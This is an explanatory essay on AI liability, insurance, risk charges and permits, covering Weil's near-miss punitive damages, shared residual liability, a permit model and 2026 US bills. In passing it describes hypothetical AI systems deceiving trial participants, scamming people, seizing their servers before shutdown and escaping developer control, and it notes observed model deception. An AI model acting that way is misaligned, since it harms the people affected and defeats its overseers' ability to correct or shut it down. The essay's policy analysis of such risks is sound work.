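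Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, and several of them are matters of degree. In the example, the damages change by $3.84 billion depending on what counts as a wide range of tasks. The formula also doesn't account for how likely the near miss was, so the damages could be much too low for a rare one. Still, a developer could predict the damages more easily than a jury's estimate of *N*. Weil told AXRP that he would welcome a simple rule that approximated his own formula, and that a legislature could write one into law. But he does not think anyone yet knows enough to design it.

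### Whether near misses will come first

Neither formula helps against a catastrophe that comes without warning. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that if some uninsurable risks are unlikely to produce near misses, developers will have too little reason to reduce them.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, suggested that a very capable system might either work properly or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil thinks several kinds of failure could fall between these two outcomes. A system whose only goal is to finish its clinical trial may not try to avoid being found out afterwards. Another might have much larger goals but act too early, perhaps because it expects further training to change them. It could scam people for money and take over the server it runs on before its owners shut it down. It is uncertain how common such failures will be, though the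 AI incidents of 2026 give some early evidence.

Weil also points out, correctly, that the threat of damages can work even if no near miss ever occurs. If a legislature passes the rule in advance, developers need only expect that a near miss is likely enough. But according to the table, the $50 billion developer has to believe the chance is at least 4%, and a company that trusts its own safeguards may think it is lower.

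Developers could also respond by preventing only the small failures. They might train a system never to deceive trial participants without making it any less likely to attempt something worse. Weil acknowledges this danger, and the elasticities in his formula are meant to address it. Suppose half the $10 million of harm in the clinical trial came from deception and half from ordinary dosing errors. If the elasticity is 1 for precautions against deception and 0.2 for precautions against dosing errors, the average is 0.6. The deceived participants would then share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and those harmed by dosing errors would share about $333 million. The company would have five times as much reason to prevent a dollar of harm from deception as a dollar of harm from dosing errors.

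However, this only divides up the total. If precautions against every kind of injury do equally little to prevent the catastrophe, the elasticities cancel out and there is no more effective precaution for the formula to reward.

If juries take *Cₜ* to mean the harm actually done, a company that cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% without making a catastrophe less likely still halves its expected punitive damages, from $200 million to $100 million. If they use expected harm, the same cut doubles the award from $20 billion to $40 billion, so the company's expected punitive damages stay the same. It could then gain only by eliminating near misses completely, or by making them so rare that it could not pay the award. This is another good reason for a statute to specify expected harm.

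Companies can suppress evidence as well as failures. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that fear of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to find those risks. He concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government or neutral experts urgently need powers to check developers' safety work in advance. This is a particular problem for Weil's scheme, because an internal test that reveals a danger would be excellent evidence for a high *N*. Weil would judge developers by what they should have known as well as what they knew, but a jury would struggle to determine what a test would have shown if nobody had run it.

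### Legal obstacles in the United States

Under current American law, most victims of an AI system would have to show that its developer failed to take some reasonable precaution that would have protected them. This is difficult when nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and courts do not treat refraining from building the system as a reasonable precaution. Weil therefore wants strict liability, which applies even to people who are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. He believes courts could add AI to that list without stretching the law much, though he does not expect them to do so by default.

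Punitive damages would require a much bigger change. They are normally available only against someone who acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, that no court has based them on a harm that never occurred. Courts also use the Constitution's Due Process Clause to limit how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. The ratio in the clinical trial is 200 to 1, and would be 2,000 to 1 if the court corrected for a 10% chance of a near miss. Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional and that the change would affect all of tort law.

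Weil largely agrees about the courts. They have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's approach in the decades since it appeared, and he does not expect them to adopt his. He puts more hope in legislation. A statute could remove the need to prove malice or recklessness, and it would warn developers in advance, which might satisfy one of the Supreme Court's concerns about due process. But he told AXRP that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes this will change if politicians begin to consider banning or pausing AI development, since making companies pay for harm is a milder step.

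A statute would also need to change how American law values death. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can sue for the dead person's loss of life. Taken literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that a judge who accepted the rest of his argument would apply the rule so literally, but he thinks current rules could lead courts to undervalue deaths.

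Legislation can also adopt strict liability without covering near misses. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make frontier developers strictly liable once a system had caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The clinical trial falls below all of these thresholds, so the company would owe nothing. A trillion-dollar loss would far exceed what the company could pay, and the bill does not require insurance. The bill would therefore be most effective for disasters between those two sizes.

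### Whether the awards would be too noisy

Trout doubts that developers would learn much from punitive damages, even if courts allowed them. Harms closely related to an uninsurable risk may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the relationship differently from case to case. So a company might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research.

Weil replies that individual juries do not have to be accurate. Both sides would bring experts, as they do in other technical cases. A developer would respond to the award it expected on average, so juries' mistakes should cancel out as long as they do not err consistently in one direction.

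This works only while the developer can afford the largest awards. Suppose it can pay at most $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $5 billion or $35 billion. The average award is $20 billion, but the developer pays either $5 billion or its full $20 billion, which averages $12.5 billion. The shortfall is worse for rare near misses, which call for awards close to the limit of what a company can pay. Trout's point about lawyers is also strong. A developer facing a $20 billion claim has a strong reason to spend heavily on its defence, which doesn't make anyone safer.

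### Insurance that scales with dangerous capability

The overconfident developers in Trout's winner's curse argument will not worry about damages. Weil would therefore involve a more cautious party, the insurer, by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The required amount would rise with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests basing the amount on anticipated capabilities before training and on measured capabilities before deployment.

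A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover accordingly. The developer could go ahead if an insurer would sell it that cover at a price it could afford, or if investors would put up the money instead. Weil prefers this to a licence that a regulator grants or refuses, because the price reflects how dangerous the system is and the developer can weigh that price against the benefits. He was still proposing strict liability, scaled insurance and punitive damages together in a talk at Harvard College in February 2026.

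Requiring insurance also makes the developer pay before anything has gone wrong. To cover a 10% chance of a $20 billion award, an insurer has to charge at least $2 billion. The law would have to let insurers cover punitive damages, which not every US state does. Weil calls the insurance requirement a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation in advance. It is close to Trout's indemnity fee, except that insurers set the price instead of a panel of experts.

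But insurers may not sell enough cover. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, policies tended to be capped at around $10 billion, half the award in the example. At $10 million a life, that would pay for 1,000 deaths. His paper assumes a limit of $1 trillion, but in the interview he suggested starting with a low limit and letting companies show that they can get more cover. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, ordinary compensation would apply to losses up to that amount, and punitive damages would address the risk of larger losses.

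A 2023 reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, recommends that the most ambitious AI companies insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. Its author considers this a modest improvement on a pause, but at first thought Hanson's plan would amount to a near-total ban. Insurers are unwilling to sell such large policies, so a strict requirement could well have that effect on companies that cannot raise the money themselves.

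### Making rival developers pay the rest

Friedman proposes getting the missing money from the developer's competitors. He models his plan, shared residual liability, on US state guaranty funds, which collect money from other insurers when one becomes insolvent.

Suppose five developers are worth $50 billion each, and one causes a $200 billion disaster. It pays $50 billion, and the other four owe $150 billion between them, in proportion to their riskiness. Friedman would estimate riskiness with a formula that might include a developer's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, calculates banks' contributions in a similar way. If the four companies' shares were 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the first two would owe $45 billion each and the others $30 billion each.

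However, the inputs Friedman lists mostly measure size. A developer that added an excellent safeguard without changing its computing power, parameters or revenue would owe as much as before, so the formula would also need some measure of safety.

The prospect of these bills gives rivals a reason to watch one another. If the first developer has a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster in a given year, the other four stand to lose $150 million a year on average. They also understand the technology better than most regulators. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. They might also form a mutual insurance company, as many of the largest US law firms have despite competing with one another. Friedman proposes that it charge safer members less and offer them more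 cover.

Monitoring a competitor is expensive, and each company bears only part of the loss it might prevent, so each might leave the monitoring to the others. A mutual insurer could do it on behalf of them all. Companies might also use safety as an excuse to slow down a competitor or learn its secrets, which is a reason to have outside auditors do the monitoring.

A developer might also take more risks if its rivals have to pay for them. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has used up its own money, so that it has as much to lose as it does now. But he is not sure this is best for AI. If the company is close to a major safety breakthrough, it may be better to keep it in business, and less scrupulous companies might buy its assets if it failed. In that case, the rivals could lend it money that it has to repay.

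The arrangement depends on ordinary liability law, since rivals owe nothing if courts rarely hold the first developer liable. It also stops working if extinction leaves no rivals to pay, or if the loss is larger than the industry can pay. In a $1 trillion disaster, the five companies could pay at most $250 billion, leaving $750 billion unpaid. At a 0.1% chance a year, the expected unpaid loss would fall from $950 million a year to $750 million. When a reader suggested spreading liability among several parties, Weil replied that he thought this would raise the largest compensable harm by "less than an order of magnitude". Even the $250 billion is optimistic, because investors would probably sell shares in every AI company after an AI disaster.

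Sharing liability could be more useful after near misses, when the companies and the courts are still functioning. Friedman designed his plan for catastrophes, but he says it can be combined with changes to the underlying liability law. Suppose rivals also had to pay whatever part of a punitive award the responsible developer could not. A near miss with a 1% chance of happening called for an award of $200 billion. That is four times what the $50 billion developer could pay, but the five companies could pay it together. Before any failure, their combined expected payment would be the full $2 billion, with $500 million falling on the developer and $1.5 billion on its rivals. Their pooled money would cover the correct award for any near miss with at least a 0.8% chance of happening, whereas the developer alone could cover it only if the chance was at least 4%.

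## The case for tests and permits instead of charges

Under a permit system, the government decides whether a model is released, whereas charges and damages leave that decision to the developer. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) use an economic model to argue for permits. They want a regulator to first limit a risky AI system to a small group of users, then approve or withdraw it depending on the trial's results.

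### A developer more optimistic than society

In their model, one developer sells an AI system over two periods. Each user pays for it and does a small amount of harm to everyone else, for example by spreading false information. Nobody knows at first how large that harm is. The developer thinks it is smaller than the rest of society does, and neither side can persuade the other. A limited release in the first period may show how large the harm is, and is more likely to do so if more people take part.

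Suppose 100 million people would each pay $200 per period for the system. If it is harmful, each person's use does $1,000 of harm to other people in total. Society puts the chance of that at 40% and the developer at 10%. Society therefore expects $400 of harm per user, twice what the user would pay, while the developer expects $100.

Suppose also that the chance of a test succeeding is the square root of the share of the population that takes part, and that a successful test removes all doubt. (The paper's model uses a more general formula and leaves some doubt.) If both periods count equally, the best test covers 9 million people. Society expects to lose $200 on each of them, or $1.8 billion in total. The test has a 30% chance of succeeding, and society thinks the system then has a 60% chance of proving safe and being worth $20 billion in the second period. The expected gain is $3.6 billion,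 which leaves $1.8 billion after subtracting the expected loss. If the test fails, the system stays off the market.

The table shows what the developer would do under four policies, if it suffers none of the harm itself.

| Policy | Users in the first period | Net benefit society expects over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 million | −$40 billion |
| Damages equal to the harm done | 100 million | −$8 billion |
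| Charge in advance of $400 per user | 20.25 million | $1.35 billion |
| Permit for the best test | 9 million | $1.8 billion |

The damages in the second row are exactly right and the developer can pay them, but they don't prevent a full release because the developer expects to collect $200 per user and pay $100. It withdraws the system only after the release has shown that the system is harmful. This is a mathematical version of Trout's winner's curse. Guerreiro and colleagues show that damages would lead the developer to choose the best test on its own if it shared society's beliefs.

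### What a charge in advance would have to correct

A charge based on the regulator's own estimate prevents the full release, since the developer would pay $400 to earn $200. But the developer still tests on too many people. It thinks the system has a 90% chance of passing, so it expects a successful test to be worth $18 billion, compared with society's $12 billion. That makes a larger test look worthwhile.

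The regulator can fix this if it knows what the developer believes. In the second period the right charge is

*T₂ = N hˢ m + χ (hˢ − hᵈ) m*

where *N* is the population and *m* the number of users. The harm that each user is expected to do to each other person is *hˢ* in society's estimate and *hᵈ* in the developer's. The developer's own exposure to the harm is *χ*, which is 1 if it suffers as much as an ordinary person and 0 if it does not suffer at all. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) fixed it at 1.

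The first part of the formula is the expected harm to the public. The second part corrects only for the developer's optimism about harm to itself, which is at most one person's share. In the example, this correction would add $300 to a $40 billion charge for a full release.

The first-period charge has the same two parts and a third,

*w π(m) N (Vᵈ − Vˢ)*

where *w* is the weight of the future relative to the present and *π(m)* is the chance that a test on *m* people works. *Vᵈ* and *Vˢ* are the gains per person that the developer and society expect from a successful test. This correction is multiplied by the whole population, because everyone is a potential customer if the system passes. For a test on 9 million people it adds $1.8 billion to a charge of $3.6 billion.

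The paper's conclusion that corrective taxes fail therefore covers two failures of very different size. In the example, society loses $9.8 billion more under damages than under the permit, and $450 million more under the uncorrected charge. The main problem with charging in advance is that developers test too much on the public.

### Why developers would pretend to be pessimistic

A regulator cannot observe what a developer believes, and asking would not help, because an optimistic developer pays more under the corrected charge. The developer in the example would avoid the $1.8 billion correction by claiming to share society's 40% estimate.

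Under Trout's survey-based fee, the same developer would gain by understating the risk instead. In the model, the regulator has already made its own estimate of the risk and uses the developer's answer only to work out how much extra discouragement the developer needs.

A regulator that doesn't know the developer's beliefs could still raise the flat charge. At $500 per user, the developer in the example would choose to test on exactly 9 million people. But at that rate, a developer that shared society's beliefs would test on only 4 million, which is too few, so the regulator has to choose one rate that suits the average developer.

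This problem does not arise in the second period. The regulator charges nothing if the system is worth releasing, and otherwise charges the full price that users would pay. Every developer then makes the right decision, whatever it believes.

### How a permit avoids the problem

Under the authors' preferred policy, the regulator limits the first release to 9 million users. Any developer at least as optimistic as society wants to reach at least that many, so it stops at the limit. The regulator must still estimate the harm, the benefits and how informative a test will be, but it does not need to know what the developer thinks. The policy would work less well on a developer more worried than society, because a limit cannot make a developer test on more people than it wants to.

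Financial regulators already use something similar. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since introduced their own. AI developers sometimes voluntarily restrict a release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks.

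The paper also shows that a tax can copy the permit. The developer would pay nothing if it tested on exactly 9 million people, and would lose all its revenue and any gain it hoped to make later if it chose any other number. The paper's result therefore applies to charges at a flat rate per user, and gives little reason to reject charges with a more complicated schedule.

### Rare and irreversible catastrophes

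The belief problem nearly disappears when both sides think a disaster is unlikely. Suppose society puts the chance at 0.1% and the developer at 0.01%, and a harmful system would cost others $1 million per user. Society then expects $1,000 of harm per user. Although the two estimates differ tenfold, both sides are almost certain that the system will pass its test, so they value the test almost equally. With a charge of $1,000 per user, the developer would test on about 1.56 million people, which is less than 3,000 above the ideal number. In the model, there is hardly any reason to prefer a permit to an advance charge for this kind of risk, although damages would still fail badly.

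The main version of the model also assumes that release is reversible. A company can shut down an online service, but it cannot recall a model it has released for anyone to download. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then allows a system only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. They do not compare this rule with a charge, but their formula implies that a charge would do just as well. With no weight on the second period, the large correction for beliefs disappears and only the $300 correction remains.

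The model's assumption that harm is proportional to the number of users is harder to apply to catastrophes. It implies that a test on 9% of the public carries 9% of the danger. But if a system could escape its developer's control, a single copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it might escape before the developer had any customers. Neither a limit on users nor a charge per user would help with that. The regulator would need to control training and internal use, or charge for them.

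The basic model also leaves out bankruptcy. The authors consider it separately, but only for the case where the developer and society agree about the risk. They assume that no tax can exceed the developer's sales revenue in the same period. Under that limit, damages fail in both periods and a charge in advance fails in the first, but the permit still works. In the original example, the state could collect only $200 of the $400 charge. Testing would cost the developer nothing after tax, so it would test on all 100 million people.

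This is a severe assumption. A developer with $50 billion could pay the $8.1 billion charge for 20.25 million test users out of its own assets. The paper also assumes that the release goes ahead even when the developer cannot pay in full. Trout's fee, by contrast, is due before training, so a government could block the training run until the developer paid.

Finally, everyone in the model knows what the system is worth to its users. The authors also judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, so they always treat the developer's optimism as a mistake. They acknowledge that damages work well if developers know much more about the risk than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce the awards.

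### Choosing between prices and quantities

Economists have compared taxes with direct limits since Martin Weitzman (1974) published *Prices vs. Quantities*. The regulator in his analysis does not know exactly what it costs firms to change their behaviour. Applied to a harmful activity, his rule gives the advantage of a charge over a limit as

*Δ = σ² (c − b) / 2c²*

Here *c* is how quickly the firm's gain from one more unit of activity falls as the firm does more, and *b* is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises. *σ²* is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating the firm's gain. If *Δ* is positive, the charge is better.

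Suppose a developer's gain from each extra unit of computing falls by $2 million per unit, and the regulator's estimate of that gain has a standard deviation of $10 million. If the harm from each extra unit rises by $0.5 million per unit, a charge is better than a limit by $18.75 million. If it rises by $10 million per unit, the limit is better by $100 million. Under a charge, a developer with unusually valuable plans will pay and use more computing than the regulator expected, which is efficient when the extra harm is modest but dangerous when harm rises steeply.

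The rule therefore seems to favour limits for AI, if systems become catastrophic beyond some threshold of capability. A charge that was slightly too low could take a developer past the threshold, while a limit just below it would not. (The formula is only an approximation for a sudden jump in harm, but the reasoning is the same.)

This argument holds only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. Suppose it could lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units of computing with equal probability, and crossing it would cause $10 billion in harm. Each extra unit in that range adds one percentage point to the chance of crossing, or $100 million in expected harm. The 60th unit adds as much expected harm as the 140th, so *b* is zero and the rule favours a charge. A regulator therefore has less reason to prefer a limit when it is very unsure where the threshold is.

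Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell replied to Weitzman in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002). They pointed out that he had compared a limit with a charge at a single rate, but a charge can rise with the harm. If each unit does $1 million of harm up to the 100th and $50 million after that, the state could charge exactly those amounts. A limit of 100 units would stop a developer whose next unit was worth $80 million, although society would gain $30 million from it. The charge would let that developer continue and stop one whose next unit was worth $40 million.

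Kaplow and Shavell's argument is a good answer to Weitzman, but it does not solve the problem of optimistic developers, because it relies on the firm being a good judge of what the activity is worth to it. In the two-period example, harm rises in a straight line with the number of users, so the $400 charge already matches it exactly. The developer still tests too much because it overestimates its future profits.

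The best policy may also differ between industries. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled a technology that spreads through many industries while society learns about its dangers. In their model, gradual adoption is best, and a policy that treats every industry alike can help but is generally not enough when companies do not bear all the damage they cause.

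Suppose each use of an AI system is worth $100 to the company, whether in customer service or virology, but does $10 of harm in customer service and $300 in virology. A uniform charge would have to exceed $100 to stop the virology use, and would then stop the customer service use too. The government could instead set separate charges for the two fields, or combine a low general charge with a temporary restriction on virology.

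As Guerreiro and colleagues explain, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information about disasters arrives with time, which is a reason to wait. Joshua Gans assumed in a 2024 paper that society learns by using the technology, which can justify spreading it faster if adoption can be reversed. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive even when nobody is using the technology.

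### If a regulator can price the risk, why not decide?

Weil objected to taxing AI on the grounds that a government able to measure the danger beforehand could simply permit or forbid each system. But to decide on a permit, the government must also know the system's benefits, whereas a charge leaves the developer to judge them. Weil himself relies on this advantage when he argues for compulsory insurance over a licence.

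Suppose two developers each plan a training run with a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so each run has an expected harm of $1 billion. One run would produce $3 billion of benefits and the other $400 million, but the regulator cannot tell which is which. If it permits both, society gains a net $1.4 billion. If it forbids both, society gains nothing. If it charges each developer $1 billion, only the run with $3 billion of benefits goes ahead, and society gains a net $2 billion.

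This assumes that a developer's profit matches the benefit to society. A company might earn $3 billion mostly by taking customers from its rivals, and so pay the charge for a training run that hardly benefits anyone else. Another might produce research worth far more to society than the company could earn from it. Developers probably know more than regulators about their own revenue, but not necessarily about the wider benefits.

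Deciding whether to grant a permit can still be easier than setting a charge when the danger is extreme. If the expected harm is between $50 billion and $500 billion and the benefits cannot exceed $3 billion, the regulator can refuse the permit without estimating the harm more precisely. A correct charge would also stop the training run, but the regulator would have to justify a specific figure even though any figure in that range would have the same effect.

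Permits do less than charges to reduce the risk that remains after approval, because a developer that has passed its test has no financial reason, apart from liability, to become safer. It would probably not buy the $100 million safeguard from the first section's example, even though the benefit to society was five times the cost. A government could use both, refusing systems above some level of danger and charging developers for the risk in those it allows. That would avoid the worst results of setting the charge too low and still give developers a financial reason to make their systems safer.

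### What Congress has proposed

The main federal safety proposals of autumn 2026 rely on tests, standards and orders rather than risk charges. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the secretary could also send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Reuters could not determine what steps would count as reasonable. The standard would give a developer that met it no reason to reduce its risks further.

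Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the November elections, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

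The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in June, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict an AI system that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this power would cover development and internal use as well as release. The power would therefore cover dangers that a limit on customers would miss. But the government would have to intervene against a system, whereas the regulator in the two-period model must approve it first.

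The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much closer to a permit system. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems and require developers of other advanced models to get government authorization to build them and approval to deploy them. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide published *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

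Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours.

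Anthropic called these "sensible policies", but Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* warns of a conflict of interest if developers pay the evaluators. The draft also seems better suited to an obvious emergency than to a small chance of an enormous loss. A judge might not regard a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster as near-term or foreseeable, even though its expected loss is $1 billion.

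Other proposals rely on liability. Two bills that Crowell & Moring describe would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. A House Democrat has also drafted legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

By 1 December, Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her version would expand incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only less strict state laws.

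Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber.

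## The case against any charge

Charges, damages and permits are justified only if the danger is serious enough for a government to act on now. Some critics deny that it is. Others agree that the danger is serious but expect a charge to make it worse, or think it is wrong to put a price on endangering people.

### Whether the catastrophe is too speculative to tax

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that train many of the most advanced AI models. In September 2026 he said there was a 0% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. He accepts that AI carries some risk, but Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* reports that he opposes a large new regulatory regime because product liability and cybersecurity laws already apply to AI companies. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) describes Huang's suspicion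 that people who warn of doom have other motives.

A month later Huang attacked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for suggesting a risk of 10% or more. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton answered that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, and that Nvidia profits from rapid development. If Hinton is right that the risk can't be calculated, 0% has no better support than 10%, but a government would struggle to justify any particular charge.

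Even if Huang is right about 2030, a charge could still cover later disasters, as well as pandemics or power failures that fall far short of killing everyone. Relying on product liability also leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's course, which further measurements resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor also classify as speculative the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's intentions. They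 expect a system that badly misreads instructions to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record or rules to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

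They would rather spend money on resilience, such as early warning systems and better defences for critical infrastructure, which would be useful however AI turns out. They do not oppose every tax on AI companies, and suggest that a tax could help pay for the arts and journalism.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the first step, that anyone can set speculative risks apart and then give them low priority. The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer's true risk of causing a $1 trillion loss is zero, and a 10% chance that it is 1% a year. The overall probability is 0.1% a year, so for the $50 billion developer in the earlier examples, the expected uncovered remainder is still $950 million. The risk being speculative doesn't reduce today's expected loss, but it does make research more valuable,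 since a conclusive study would either cut the charge to zero or raise it to $9.5 billion.

But the 10% is still someone's estimate. If another expert put it at 0.01%, the charge would fall to $950,000. This is the sceptics' best point, and it is stronger against a precise charge than against a modest one. Resilience does not entirely avoid the problem because, as Weil argued, every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger.

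The argument about early failures is weaker, since a system might behave well in tests and cause harm once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They treat deception as an engineering problem and think developers have the advantage, partly because developers can examine a system's internal workings. They may be right, but a charge would strengthen a developer's financial reason to solve that problem.

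### Benefits that developers do not get paid for

A new drug or scientific discovery can help many people who never pay the AI company behind it. AI can also reduce other dangers. Google has added language models to tools that search open-source software for security flaws, and the updated tools found potential problems more effectively than earlier methods. This makes everyone who uses the software safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar gains in screening for dangerous genetic sequences, and warn that restricting AI could leave defenders worse off.

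A charge that counted these benefits would be

*T = p × (H − A) − B − R*

where *B* is the yearly benefit to people who do not pay for it and *R* is the reduction in expected losses from other dangers. If the developer in the example created $600 million of unpaid benefits and reduced other expected losses by $500 million, its net charge would be minus $150 million. The government would owe it money.

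This is sound economics, but it depends on *B* and *R*, which are no easier to estimate than *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits society would lose by restricting AI. The sign of *R* is also in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online and the same controls on dangerous materials would work in either case. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, instead treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. If AI makes an attack more likely, the expected loss rises, even though controls on materials may well be the best defence.

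Weil would reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. Weil was replying to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who worried that strict liability might hinder innovation, but his point applies equally to charges. Letting developers impose risks for free is also a subsidy, but a badly aimed one. Suppose two developers each produce $600 million of benefits they aren't paid for, but one has a 0.2% chance of causing the trillion-dollar loss and the other a 0.05% chance. Waiving the charge is worth $1.9 billion to the first and $475 million to the second, so the more dangerous company gets four times as much help for the same benefits.

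Weil accepts that his reply can fail. There may be a case for not charging developers for their risks if the charge would prevent more public benefit than harm, and if the government has no more precise way to reward the benefit. Suppose a training run with $1 billion of expected harm would earn its developer $800 million and give outsiders another $500 million. The run is worth a net $300 million to society, but the developer would cancel it if charged the full $1 billion. A $500 million subsidy would make the run profitable again. Society loses the $300 million if officials can't tell which runs will produce such benefits, or if Congress passes the charge without the subsidy.

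A government that is confident of the average benefit but can't trace it to particular projects could deduct a fixed allowance from every developer's bill. Halving the rate would also let the run go ahead, but it would halve the reward for safety. With a fixed allowance, a developer that removed $400 million of expected harm would still save the full $400 million, as long as its bill did not fall below zero.

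### When a charge moves the danger elsewhere

Faivre and Cen warn that companies taxed on their electricity or water use may move their computing to the country with the lowest taxes. The country they left could still be harmed, because an engineered pandemic can cross borders. Its government would also have less power to inspect their work.

Suppose a country's developers carry out ten training runs a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. After the government introduces a charge, five of the runs move to a less careful developer abroad. The companies that stay buy safeguards that halve their risk, so their five runs now have an expected loss of $2.5 billion. The total expected loss falls only if the five runs abroad account for less than $7.5 billion, or a risk below 0.15% each. If the foreign developer's risk is 0.2% per run,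 the total rises to $12.5 billion, a quarter more than before the charge.

More generally, total risk rises when

*(1 − s)r + sk > 1*

where *s* is the share of activity that moves. The risk of each run that stays is *r* times its original level, and the risk of each run that moves is *k* times its original level. The table shows the turning point when the charge halves the risk of the runs that stay.

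| Runs that move, out of ten | Risk per run abroad above which total risk rises |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% |
| 3 | 0.22% |
| 5 | 0.15% |
| 8 | 0.11% |

If a charge drives half the activity to a developer more than twice as dangerous, total risk rises even if the companies that stay become perfectly safe. But the charge may also stop some training runs altogether, and each run that stops instead of moving strengthens the case for the charge.

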